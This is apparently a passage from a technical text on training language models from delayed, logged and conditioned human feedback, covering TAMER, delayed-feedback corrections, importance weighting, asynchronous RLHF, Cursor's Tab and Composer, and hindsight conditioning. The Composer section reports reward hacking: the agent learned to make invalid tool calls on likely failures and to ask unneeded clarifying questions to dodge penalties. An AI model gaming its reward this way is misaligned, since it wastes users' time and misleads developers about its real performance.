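In TAMER, an early system in which a person watches an agent and rewards it directly, feedback arrived fractions of a second late. In the experiments reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers watched a computer play a game and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so a trainer could judge each move. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can respond.

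Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press over the recent actions, according to how long people usually take to react. Let $f$ be the probability density of the delay between an action and the key press. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(u)\,du.$$

An action's credit for a piece of feedback is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action, so the credits add up to one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that trainers react after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the feedback comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

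The method assumes that each press targets a single action. Knox and Stone concede that this is sometimes wrong but expect little harm, because neighbouring actions share the credit. The agent doesn't learn from periods without a press, since the trainer may have stopped watching. In the experiment, 19 people trained agents in Mountain Car, and over 20 attempts these agents had better total results on average than a conventional learning algorithm with either of two settings. The experiment didn't include a version without credit spreading, so it can't show how much the spreading contributed.

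*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to a neural network that learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback. It allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, a window more than nine times as wide. A wide window allows for slow reactions but also applies feedback to more actions that the trainer wasn't judging.

Timing is a much weaker guide to which response prompted a reaction when the reaction comes the next morning and the window contains every response from the previous day. Knox and Stone left such cases to future work. For written complaints, the content is usually better evidence than the time. If the user says a draft got the day of a meeting wrong, only a draft that named a day can be at fault.

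### No, or not yet

Suppose users will eventually give a thumbs-up to 200 of 1,000 drafts, and the delay between displaying a draft and receiving its thumbs-up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes. After $t$ minutes, a share $1-e^{-t/30}$ of these approvals has arrived. If the log records feedback for only 30 minutes after each draft is displayed, it contains 63% of the approvals, or 126. The other 74 approved drafts go into the training data as failures, and the measured approval rate is 12.6% instead of 20%.

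Missing late approvals can change how responses rank, because some kinds of response take longer to judge than others. The ranking would stay the same if every kind lost the same share of its approvals, as it does when all users are equally reluctant to send hearts. Suppose users approve 20% of emails after an average of 10 minutes, and 20% of computer programs after an average of an hour, because they run the program first. After 30 minutes, the log has 95% of the approvals for emails and 39% of those for programs. The recorded approval rates are 19% and 8%, and a model trained on them would learn to avoid responses that take longer to check.

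Advertisers met this problem early, because a purchase can follow an advertisement by as much as a month. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a second model, which predicts the delay. It helps determine whether a user who hasn't bought anything should count as a "no" or whether it is too early to tell. Let $q(x)$ be the predicted chance of eventual approval and $\lambda(x)$ the predicted rate of reaction, which is one divided by the average delay. The loss for a response that has had no reaction after $t$ minutes is

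$$-\log\big[\,1-q(x)+q(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)\,t}\,\big].$$

The bracket adds the probabilities of the two possible explanations for the silence, that the user will never approve and that the user will approve but hasn't yet. An approval after $d$ minutes contributes $-\log q(x)-\log\lambda(x)+\lambda(x)\,d$, which trains both models. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 drafts. The last column compares how strongly silence lowers the predicted approval with how strongly a definite "no" lowers it.

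| Minutes since display | Approvals already in | Chance that a silent draft will still be approved | Push from silence, relative to a definite "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 17.5% | 13% |
| 30 | 63% | 8.4% | 58% |
| 60 | 86% | 3.3% | 84% |
| 120 | 98% | 0.5% | 98% |

A delay model can't reliably tell from a fresh log whether many users will approve of a response slowly or fewer will approve quickly. If 20% of users eventually approve, after an average of 30 minutes, 3.1% will have approved within five minutes. If 40% eventually approve, after an average of an hour, the figure is 3.2%. The difference becomes clear only much later (20% against 35% after two hours), so the developer also needs some older data.

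Twitter's advertising team found a correction that needs no delay model. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, report that even a five-minute delay in updating their model could be very damaging, because campaigns changed so quickly. They therefore entered every advertisement as a negative example immediately and added a second, positive copy if the user clicked. With the drafts above, this produces 1,000 negatives and 200 positives, so a model trained on them predicts a rate $b$ of 200/1,200, or 16.7%. The true rate follows from

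$$p=\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{200}{1{,}000}=20\%.$$

In a week of live tests, this correction raised revenue per thousand requests by 54% compared with training on the same kind of stream without a correction. A variant that reweights the examples raised it by 55%. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary use. In offline tests on 668 million advertisements, both corrections did slightly better than a delay model. On a smaller public dataset with longer delays, neither the delay model nor the first correction was significantly better than no correction.

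Recording a provisional "no" until a "yes" arrives is better suited to a model that predicts reactions than to one that writes text. In a model that writes text, the "no" makes a response less likely until the "yes" reverses it, and users see the altered model in the meantime. Ktena and colleagues note that the updates from false negatives always come before the updates that correct them.

A developer can also divide the waiting time into periods and learn from each as soon as it ends. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) trains one predictor per period, using only users who had not acted before that period began. Suppose the chances of approval are 10% in the first ten minutes, 8% in the rest of the first hour for users who haven't yet approved, and 3% in the rest of the day for those who still haven't. The overall chance is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97, or 19.7%. A draft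 shown 20 minutes ago can already train the first predictor, although its final result is unknown. On advertising data, the method did about as well as an advanced method designed for delays. It also predicts when a reaction will come.

The simplest option is a fixed cut-off, but the developer must choose how long to wait. Suppose drafts appear at a steady rate for two hours, data collection must then stop, and the developer uses only drafts that have had their full waiting time. Waiting 40 minutes captures 49% of all approvals. Waiting 10 minutes captures only 26%, because most approvals come later, and waiting 90 minutes captures only 24%, because few drafts are old enough. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves the related result that a moderate wait can be strictly better than taking labels immediately when collection must end at a fixed time.

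In code completion, the wait for feedback can be very short, because a suggestion at the cursor is useful only for a moment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open system modelled on the code editor Cursor. If the user presses Tab, the system records an acceptance. If the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, it records a rejection. If the delay before acceptance were exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 seconds, that cut-off would catch 96% of acceptances. If the mean were 10 seconds for long suggestions because they take longer to read, it would catch only 63% of theirs. The rest would be recorded as rejections, so training would favour short suggestions even if users accepted long ones just as often.

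The reported experiment doesn't test the cut-off, because the team had too few users and used a language model to score the completions instead. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 6.5 without this training.

### Text from an older model

Even a correctly labelled reaction may concern a response from a model that is no longer in use. The policy gradient needs an average over responses from the current policy $\pi$, but the log contains responses from an older policy $\mu$. Importance weights correct for the difference. For any quantity $g$,

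$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,g(x,y)\right].$$

In an earlier example, 80% of the logged drafts were long, the current policy wrote long and short drafts equally often, and every draft was rated 8. Without a baseline, the policy drifted toward long drafts by an average of 2.4 per step. Importance weighting multiplies each long draft's step by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each short draft's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The average step becomes 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 4 = 0, so the drift disappears.

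The weights can't correct for responses that the old policy never generated. They also become extreme for long texts, because the weight for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. For another response of the same length, with each probability 1% lower, the weight is about 0.0066. The first response then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, even though each token's probability has changed by only 1%.

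Real ratios vary from token to token, and a few responses dominate the average. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 logged responses of 500 tokens are equivalent to about 67 fresh ones by the usual measure of effective sample size.

PPO avoids the product by weighting each token by its own ratio, so no weight exceeds 1.01 in the example where every ratio is 1.01. It also clips the ratios, usually at 0.8 and 1.2, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes the limit in the direction of the update. Using separate ratios introduces bias, because each one ignores how likely the current policy would be to write the preceding text. The ratios can also still move outside the limits, because updates from other tokens change the same model parameters.

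*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several refinements. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, adjusts it for length, which turns the weight of 145 back into 1.01, and then clips it. CISPO clips the token weights themselves. M2PO ignores the most extreme tokens until the weights in a batch vary less than a set amount.

### Asynchronous training with an instant judge

Researchers study stale text mostly because it is a side effect of keeping processors busy, not because human feedback is slow. Generating responses and updating weights take different software and often different processors. If the two steps alternate, one group of processors sits idle while the other works. Asynchronous training runs both steps at once, so the model always trains on text generated by a slightly older version of itself.

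In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much staleness several algorithms tolerate. A reward model scored every response immediately, so only generation and training were asynchronous and no human judgment arrived late. They trained a model with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The model wrote enough summaries for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. When $N$ was 64, the last update used summaries from a policy 63 updates old.

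PPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that estimates its baseline from sampled answers, both did best with fresh text and much worse as $N$ grew, though the difference between one update and two was small. Online DPO tolerated staleness best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Its advantage isn't explained by the fact that it trains on two summaries per prompt while the others train on one, because a method that also sampled two summaries and imitated the better one lost its performance with stale text. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the comparison inside DPO's loss.

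Larger policies also tolerated late feedback better. For a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, even the result at 64 was close to the best. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect.

In the actual asynchronous runs, the text was only one step old:

| Task and model | Result, synchronous | Result, asynchronous | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 38% |
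| School mathematics, Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 41% |

For mathematics, the paper calls the asynchronous run 68% faster, which refers to speed. The time fell from 218 minutes to 129.

Later experiments differ on how much staleness is safe. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy under GRPO and two related methods when the number of updates per batch of text rose from 4 to 16. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO was essentially unaffected up to 64 updates and declined only at 128. The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness, because a policy can move further in 4 large updates than in 64 small ones. The models and batches also differed, so neither result gives a general limit.

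Training can fail abruptly. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs that differed only in random seed all collapsed at the same batch, which suggests a systematic cause. *BAPO* (2025) found that staler text led to more clipping, less varied output and less stable training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to rejected responses containing a token that the current policy has already made unlikely. The harmful updates come from the text after that token. This resembles the squeezing effect, in which penalising text that the model is very unlikely to write mostly raises the probability of its most likely outputs.

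Several newer methods try to separate useful stale text from harmful text. *Stale but Stable* (2026) sets tighter limits for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows larger changes where the model was uncertain about the next token, because probabilities naturally vary more there. Its method trained stably on text up to 30 versions old and matched synchronous GRPO at 2.6 times the speed. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* uses no importance weights to compare the old and current policies. Its method scored between 46.3% and 46.6% at every staleness level from 8 to 128 updates.

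The other approach is to generate text with more recent weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model in simulated sessions, where a single attempt can be very long. The servers that generate text switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt, so its later tokens come from a newer version of the model. The model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and small numerical differences can make the generating and training software choose different ones even when the weights are identical. To correct this, Cursor records the choices made during generation and reuses most of them in training.

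Staleness in these experiments is measured in updates, and the rewards come from programs or models. When feedback comes from people, the staleness caused by a delay depends on how often the developer updates the model. With one update a minute, a judgment that takes a day is 1,440 updates late, but with one update a week it may not be late at all.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor has described two products that learn from users' reactions within hours. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

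The company wanted fewer distracting suggestions. One solution is a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used such a filter in 2022, with 11 inputs and a threshold of 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stay silent when a suggestion was unlikely to help. In the simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

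$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a policy that maximises it shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The same method works for any threshold $t$, with rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$. Zero is the reward for showing no suggestion, whereas the zero of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. The reward used in practice is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

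Cursor trains Tab with the policy gradient. After each update, it releases the new version to users and collects their reactions to it before updating again, which avoids the need for importance weights. A cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, in which Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests if traffic is even. A programmer probably accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, so nearly all of this time goes to releasing the model and gathering data.

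The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab had mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected, which was the purpose of the reward. Cursor doesn't say how much of the improvement came from this training rather than from other differences between the two models. An accepted suggestion may also be wrong, since a programmer can accept it and delete the code a minute later.

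### Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

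Each of Cursor's training cycles takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the training text entirely or almost entirely on-policy. The rewards are still noisy enough to require large batches. Cursor expects that training on older text would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

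Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by assigning users to them in a live test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the number of users nor the margin of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than an immediate acceptance, because the programmer has had time to find its faults. But whether an edit stays takes longer to observe, and some edits remain only because nobody has looked at them again.

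Training on real reactions also exposed two flaws in how Cursor calculated rewards. One involved the tool calls Composer often has to make, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples don't change the weights, so training neither rewarded nor penalized invalid calls directly. They probably became more common because penalties made ordinary failed attempts less probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

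The other flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the code it wrote. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's chatbots had the opposite problem, asking fewer questions after training on hearts.

Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, and this is intended for Tab. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but one who asks Composer for an edit and gets an unnecessary question loses time. A reward of zero for inaction therefore works only if inaction doesn't inconvenience the user.

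Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. It predicts, without offering data yet, that feedback will become rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A finished result may be easier to judge, but one verdict would cover hours of work, making it harder to find the step that caused a failure. If a task and the user's reply together take more than five hours, the verdict will usually arrive after a newer version has replaced the one that did the work. Cursor would then have to train on text from the older version or release new versions less often.

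## Training a model on its answers labelled with their verdicts

Hindsight conditioning places the verdict in the model's context, next to the request, and trains the model to predict the answer from both, whereas the methods described so far use the verdict to raise or lower the answer's probability. This is ordinary text prediction, so it needs no value network or importance weights. Bad answers serve as examples of what to predict when the verdict is "bad". To use the trained model, the developer adds the verdict "good" to each new request.

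### Turning a miss into a hit

The idea of relabelling failures comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little except that the shot failed, but the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal the agent reached, and trains on both copies.

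"Hindsight Experience Replay" trains an agent on its failed attempts by relabelling them with goals they did reach. The paper tests this on a puzzle in which an agent has to turn one row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. Every step gets the same penalty until the rows match, so the agent gets no hint that it is getting closer. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, which have about 8,000 possible arrangements. With relabelling, it solved rows of 50 bits, which have about a million billion. In simulation, a robot arm trained with relabelling learned to push, slide and lift objects to a target almost perfectly, but the same algorithm without relabelling learned none of these tasks.

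The method requires a way to find, for any outcome, a goal that the outcome satisfies. For a puck, that goal is the place where it stopped. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on relabelling, points out that relabelling guarantees some reward even from failed attempts. But relabelling depends on the agent getting near the real goal by chance. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that this chance falls exponentially as the goal gets further away.

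A developer who knew that a draft was too long for Dana could relabel the request as one for a long email, since the draft would be a good response to that. A thumbs-down doesn't identify the fault, so the developer could only change the goal to "write a draft that the user dislikes". A model learns far less about writing good drafts from reaching that goal than it learns about hitting the net from a near miss.

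### A tag before each answer

Conditional fine-tuning puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each answer during training and always supplies the "good" tag after training. It resembles the Decision Transformer of 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that model as predicting an agent's actions from the total reward still to come. Giving the model a high total is meant to produce good actions.

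Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tagged every sentence, or every line of code, according to whether its score passed a threshold. In the test on offensive language, the average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. The same automatic classifier scored both the training text and the model's output, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding what that classifier detects.

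The alternative to tagging documents was to discard those with low scores. Filtering produced cleaner output than tagging only in the test on Python style. Tagging gave one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability in all three tests. With tags, the model could learn grammar and facts from offensive text without learning to write that way when asked for good text. Tagging from the start worked at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with tags.

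In fine-tuning, the tags are usually new to the model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets each tag's initial representation to the average of the model's existing token representations, plus a little random noise. The two tags therefore start out almost identical, and the model has to learn the difference from the examples.

### What asking for a good answer yields

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model behind the training data wrote answer $y$, and $a(x,y)$ the chance that people judge that answer good. The answer then appears with a "good" tag in a share $\mu(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$ of the examples for the prompt. Dividing by the total share of "good" tags gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would learn:

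$$\pi(y\mid x,\text{good})=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\mu(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}.$$

Suppose the model can write three answers:

| Answer | Old probability | Chance of approval | Product | Probability when asked for a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Average approval rises from 0.26 to 0.53, but the best answer, C, is still not the most likely one, because it was rare to begin with. In general, if $\bar a$ is the old average approval, the new average is

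$$\bar a+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a}.$$

In theory, then, approval never falls, and it rises only if the old model's answers differed in quality.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this policy is also the solution to a KL-penalised objective. If the reward is $\log a$ and $\beta$ is 1, the objective's multiplier, $e^{r/\beta}$, equals $a$, which gives the formula above with $\mu$ as the reference policy.

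The developer therefore can't choose a lighter penalty. If the reward were the approval rate and $\beta$ were 0.1, the best policy would write C 96% of the time and have an average approval of 0.88. Conditioning can get closer to this if the developer asks the trained model for good answers, collects new verdicts on them and trains again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $a$ once more, so $k$ rounds have the same effect as setting $\beta$ to $1/k$. After a second round, C has a probability of 0.59 and average approval is 0.71.

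Conditioning has an advantage over KTO in that it needs no separate baselines for an easy email and a hard tax question. The sum in the formula is the average approval for the prompt, and text prediction accounts for it automatically because the probabilities learned for each prompt must sum to one. But the result still depends on the source of the logged drafts. If 80% of them were long and users liked all drafts equally, the trained model would write long drafts 80% of the time, regardless of how often the current model writes them.

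The bad answers have no direct role in the formula, so if training could set every probability separately, the result would be the same as discarding them and imitating the good ones. Bad answers can help only because the model uses the same weights under both tags, as when it learned grammar from offensive text. But training never directly lowers a bad answer's probability, so it avoids the collapse that unlimited penalties can cause.

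### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers to one prompt into a single training sequence. For Dana's email, the sequence could contain the request, "a bad answer is", the long draft, "a good answer is" and the short draft. The researchers produced the labels by filling in fixed templates according to people's comparisons, rather than using written comments. When they used the trained model, they supplied only the positive label.

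The model reads the labels but isn't trained to predict them, because the loss covers only answer tokens. The paper is inconsistent about which answers count towards the loss. Its formula includes the tokens of every answer, but where it describes training, the loss is averaged over the last answer only. Some templates put the better answer first, so under the formula the model is also trained to write a good answer with no bad one before it. The researchers used the model to write answers this way, but it would get no such training if only the last answer counted.

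The two answers are often similar, so the model could predict the later one largely by copying the earlier one. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

The Chain of Hindsight experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family. The training data combined comparisons of summaries, of dialogues, and of answers to questions from the WebGPT project. 75 paid labellers compared Chain of Hindsight with each alternative, and some of their judgments were ties.

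| Alternative | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Summaries: alternative preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| Imitating good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| PPO with a reward model | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

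Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of the comparisons with PPO on summaries and 59% of those with conditional fine-tuning. Its lead over PPO was almost as large as its lead over plain imitation (14.5 points against 15.8), which suggests that PPO improved very little on plain imitation. PPO added much more in the InstructGPT study, so this PPO baseline was probably weak, although Liu and colleagues say they tuned it. They give no margins of error and did not compare their method with DPO, which appeared the same year.

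The variety of labels made little difference. When labellers compared the full method with a version that used only simple good and bad labels, they judged 74.3% of the comparisons ties, preferred the full method in 15.1% and preferred the simpler version in 10.6%. The chain helped more clearly when the researchers asked for a better summary than the last one. The trained model improved on its second and third attempts, while the PPO model did not.

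Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than imitation on small models and better on larger ones. A later comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues suggests the opposite trend for conditional fine-tuning, a simpler method that gives each answer one tag. On the models they used to compare KTO with DPO, it did worse than methods such as DPO, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods gained much over supervised training alone.

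One possible reason is that DPO can use a light KL penalty, whereas one round of conditioning cannot. The comparison did not include Chain of Hindsight, so it can't show whether a second answer in the context would have closed the gap. But Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that their method would compete with current methods, because they come from models that are now several years old and show only a modest lead over a single tag.

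### "Generate a correct answer"

In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) relabelled the instruction to match the answer. The model tries to answer a question after the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If a program finds the answer wrong, the instruction in the training example becomes "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on the relabelled examples and tries again.

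Two extra terms in the loss keep the answers varied and make each answer more likely under its own instruction and question than under others. On 12 reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large, a small Google model, had these average accuracies:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| PPO | 34.7% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 56.2% |
| Relabelling | 67.7% |
| Supervised training on the right answers | 64.1% |

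The comparison with imitation is the most useful because the two methods used the same code and settings and differed in whether they discarded the wrong answers. More than half of the 11.5-point difference comes from two of the 12 tasks, in which the model must track swaps of coloured balls among five or seven people. Training on the wrong answers therefore seems to have helped a lot on some problems but only a little on most.

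The method was also fragile. Accuracy on a task about ordering three objects fell from 91.7% to 48.3% without the term that keeps answers varied, and to 23.3% without label smoothing, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

### Keeping the comment

Labelling an answer only "wrong" leaves out whatever else the reviewer noticed. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues instead uses the reviewer's written comment as the label. The model answers a problem, a reviewer comments on the answer, and the model trains to predict that answer from the problem and the comment. To get good answers after training, the developer gives the model a favourable comment along with each new problem.

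Training then continues on new answers, which the model writes with a favourable comment in its context. The reviewer comments on each answer, and the training example pairs the answer with that comment instead of the favourable one. If the model was asked for something "correct and clear" and wrote nonsense, it learns to associate the nonsense with the reviewer's complaint.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and general reasoning. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the reviewer and also supplied the numerical scores for GRPO.

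| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, existing answers only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, existing answers then new ones | 38.7% | 47.8% |

When training on existing answers, keeping the comments worked slightly less well than discarding the wrong answers, which fits the formula. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from repeating the process with new answers. The final results matched GRPO's best, so the experiment shows that comments can replace scores, but it doesn't show that their extra detail makes a better model.

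The comments controlled what the model wrote. On the benchmark MATH500, accuracy was 68.5% after a wholly favourable comment and 17.1% after a wholly unfavourable one. After a comment that mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the favourable comment. A standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen was more accurate but hardly reacted to the comments, and its accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 77.5%. A model therefore needs more than an understanding of the words to condition its answers on them.

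If verdicts were perfectly reliable, the formula would give every wrong answer a probability of zero, so accuracy would be 100% on any problem the old model could ever solve. The measured accuracy was 68.5%, only 4.7 points above the untrained model's 63.8%. GPT-5-nano's comments contained some errors, but a larger obstacle is probably that the verdict depends on the whole answer, while the model has to act on it from the first token. Knowing that early which tokens lead to a correct answer is nearly as hard as solving the problem.

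Repeated conditioning can also exaggerate whatever the comment praises. When the favourable comments mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for conciseness and then trained on those answers conditioned on that praise. Answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. The formula predicts this shrinking, because each round multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of earning the same comment again. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem by removing comments about length.

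### When a good verdict is luck

Random errors in a good-or-bad verdict weaken conditioning without reversing it. If 20% of the verdicts on the three answers in the example are flipped, the approval rates appear as 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74. Asking the model for a good answer then raises true approval from 0.26 to 0.38, instead of the 0.53 it would reach without the errors.

Lucky ratings mislead the model more when the developer asks for an exceptional result. Suppose half of the drafts in a log are plain and half contain a joke. Every user gives a plain draft four stars. A joking draft gets five stars from 30% of users and one star from the rest, for an average of 2.2. Every five-star draft in the log contains a joke, so a model asked for five stars always includes a joke, however much data of the same kind it is trained on.

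*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the same failure in a simple game. One action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. An agent trained on equal numbers of each action and asked for a reward of 1 still picks the second action a third of the time, even with unlimited data. The paper proves that an agent reliably achieves the result it is asked for only if that result carries no extra information about chance events along the way.

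They name conversation as a task that involves chance. In the earlier example of two meetings with Dana, suppose guessing which one to move satisfies the user 50% of the time, and asking satisfies the user 90% of the time. If the log contains as many guesses as questions, a model asked for a successful conversation still guesses 36% of the time, because it has learned from the lucky guesses.

To fix this, they group attempts by what the agent did and label each attempt with its group's average result. In the gambling game, this achieved the best possible average, 1.0, while ordinary conditioning averaged −0.02. For the drafts, a developer could label each one with the average rating a reward model predicts for it, which would give the plain draft the higher label. This removes much of the luck from the labels, but it requires the reward model that conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

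### When good verdicts are rare

Rare approval doesn't change the policy that conditioning aims for, because only the ratios between approval rates matter. If users put hearts on the three answers in the example at rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.09%, the target probabilities are still 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. But collecting 1,000 hearts would take about 3.8 million answers. Almost every training example would carry the other tag, so the model would have few examples from which to learn the "heart" tag. If it never learned the difference between the tags, asking for a heart would produce the old policy.

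The developer can discard most of the answers without hearts to balance the data. The trained model needs no correction afterwards, unlike a reward model's predictions, because the target depends only on the answers with hearts. Missing hearts also don't change the target if users are equally reluctant to send them for every kind of answer. Otherwise, asking the model for an answer with a heart favours whatever prompts users to react, such as the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot.

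Luo and colleagues hope that written comments can make up for a lack of wholly good examples. An image generator can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. Similarly, a model trained on answers labelled "correct but long-winded" and "short but wrong" might be able to write one that is short and correct. For their experiment, they kept only problems that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and chose one answer of each kind per problem. Half of the answers in the first stage were therefore correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method works when successes are rare. Their proof also covers only comments that occur in the training data.

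Zhang and colleagues tested relabelling on tasks where the model rarely succeeded at first. On the task with seven people swapping balls, relabelling raised accuracy from 6.6% to 42.6%. The model chose from seven options, so even guessing produced some correct answers to learn from. Guesses were rarely correct when the task was to sort words alphabetically, and accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 3.4%, the same as from imitating the few correct answers. The program labelled a list with two words out of place as wrong, just like a list in random order, so relabelling gained nothing from near misses. Supervised training on the right answers raised accuracy to 24.7%.

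## Learning from the user's next message

The methods so far start from a choice, a rating, a click or a comment written to judge an answer. Most users provide none of these, but many write another message. If the user answers the draft to Dana with "Shorter, please", the developer learns, without asking for a rating, that the draft was too long.

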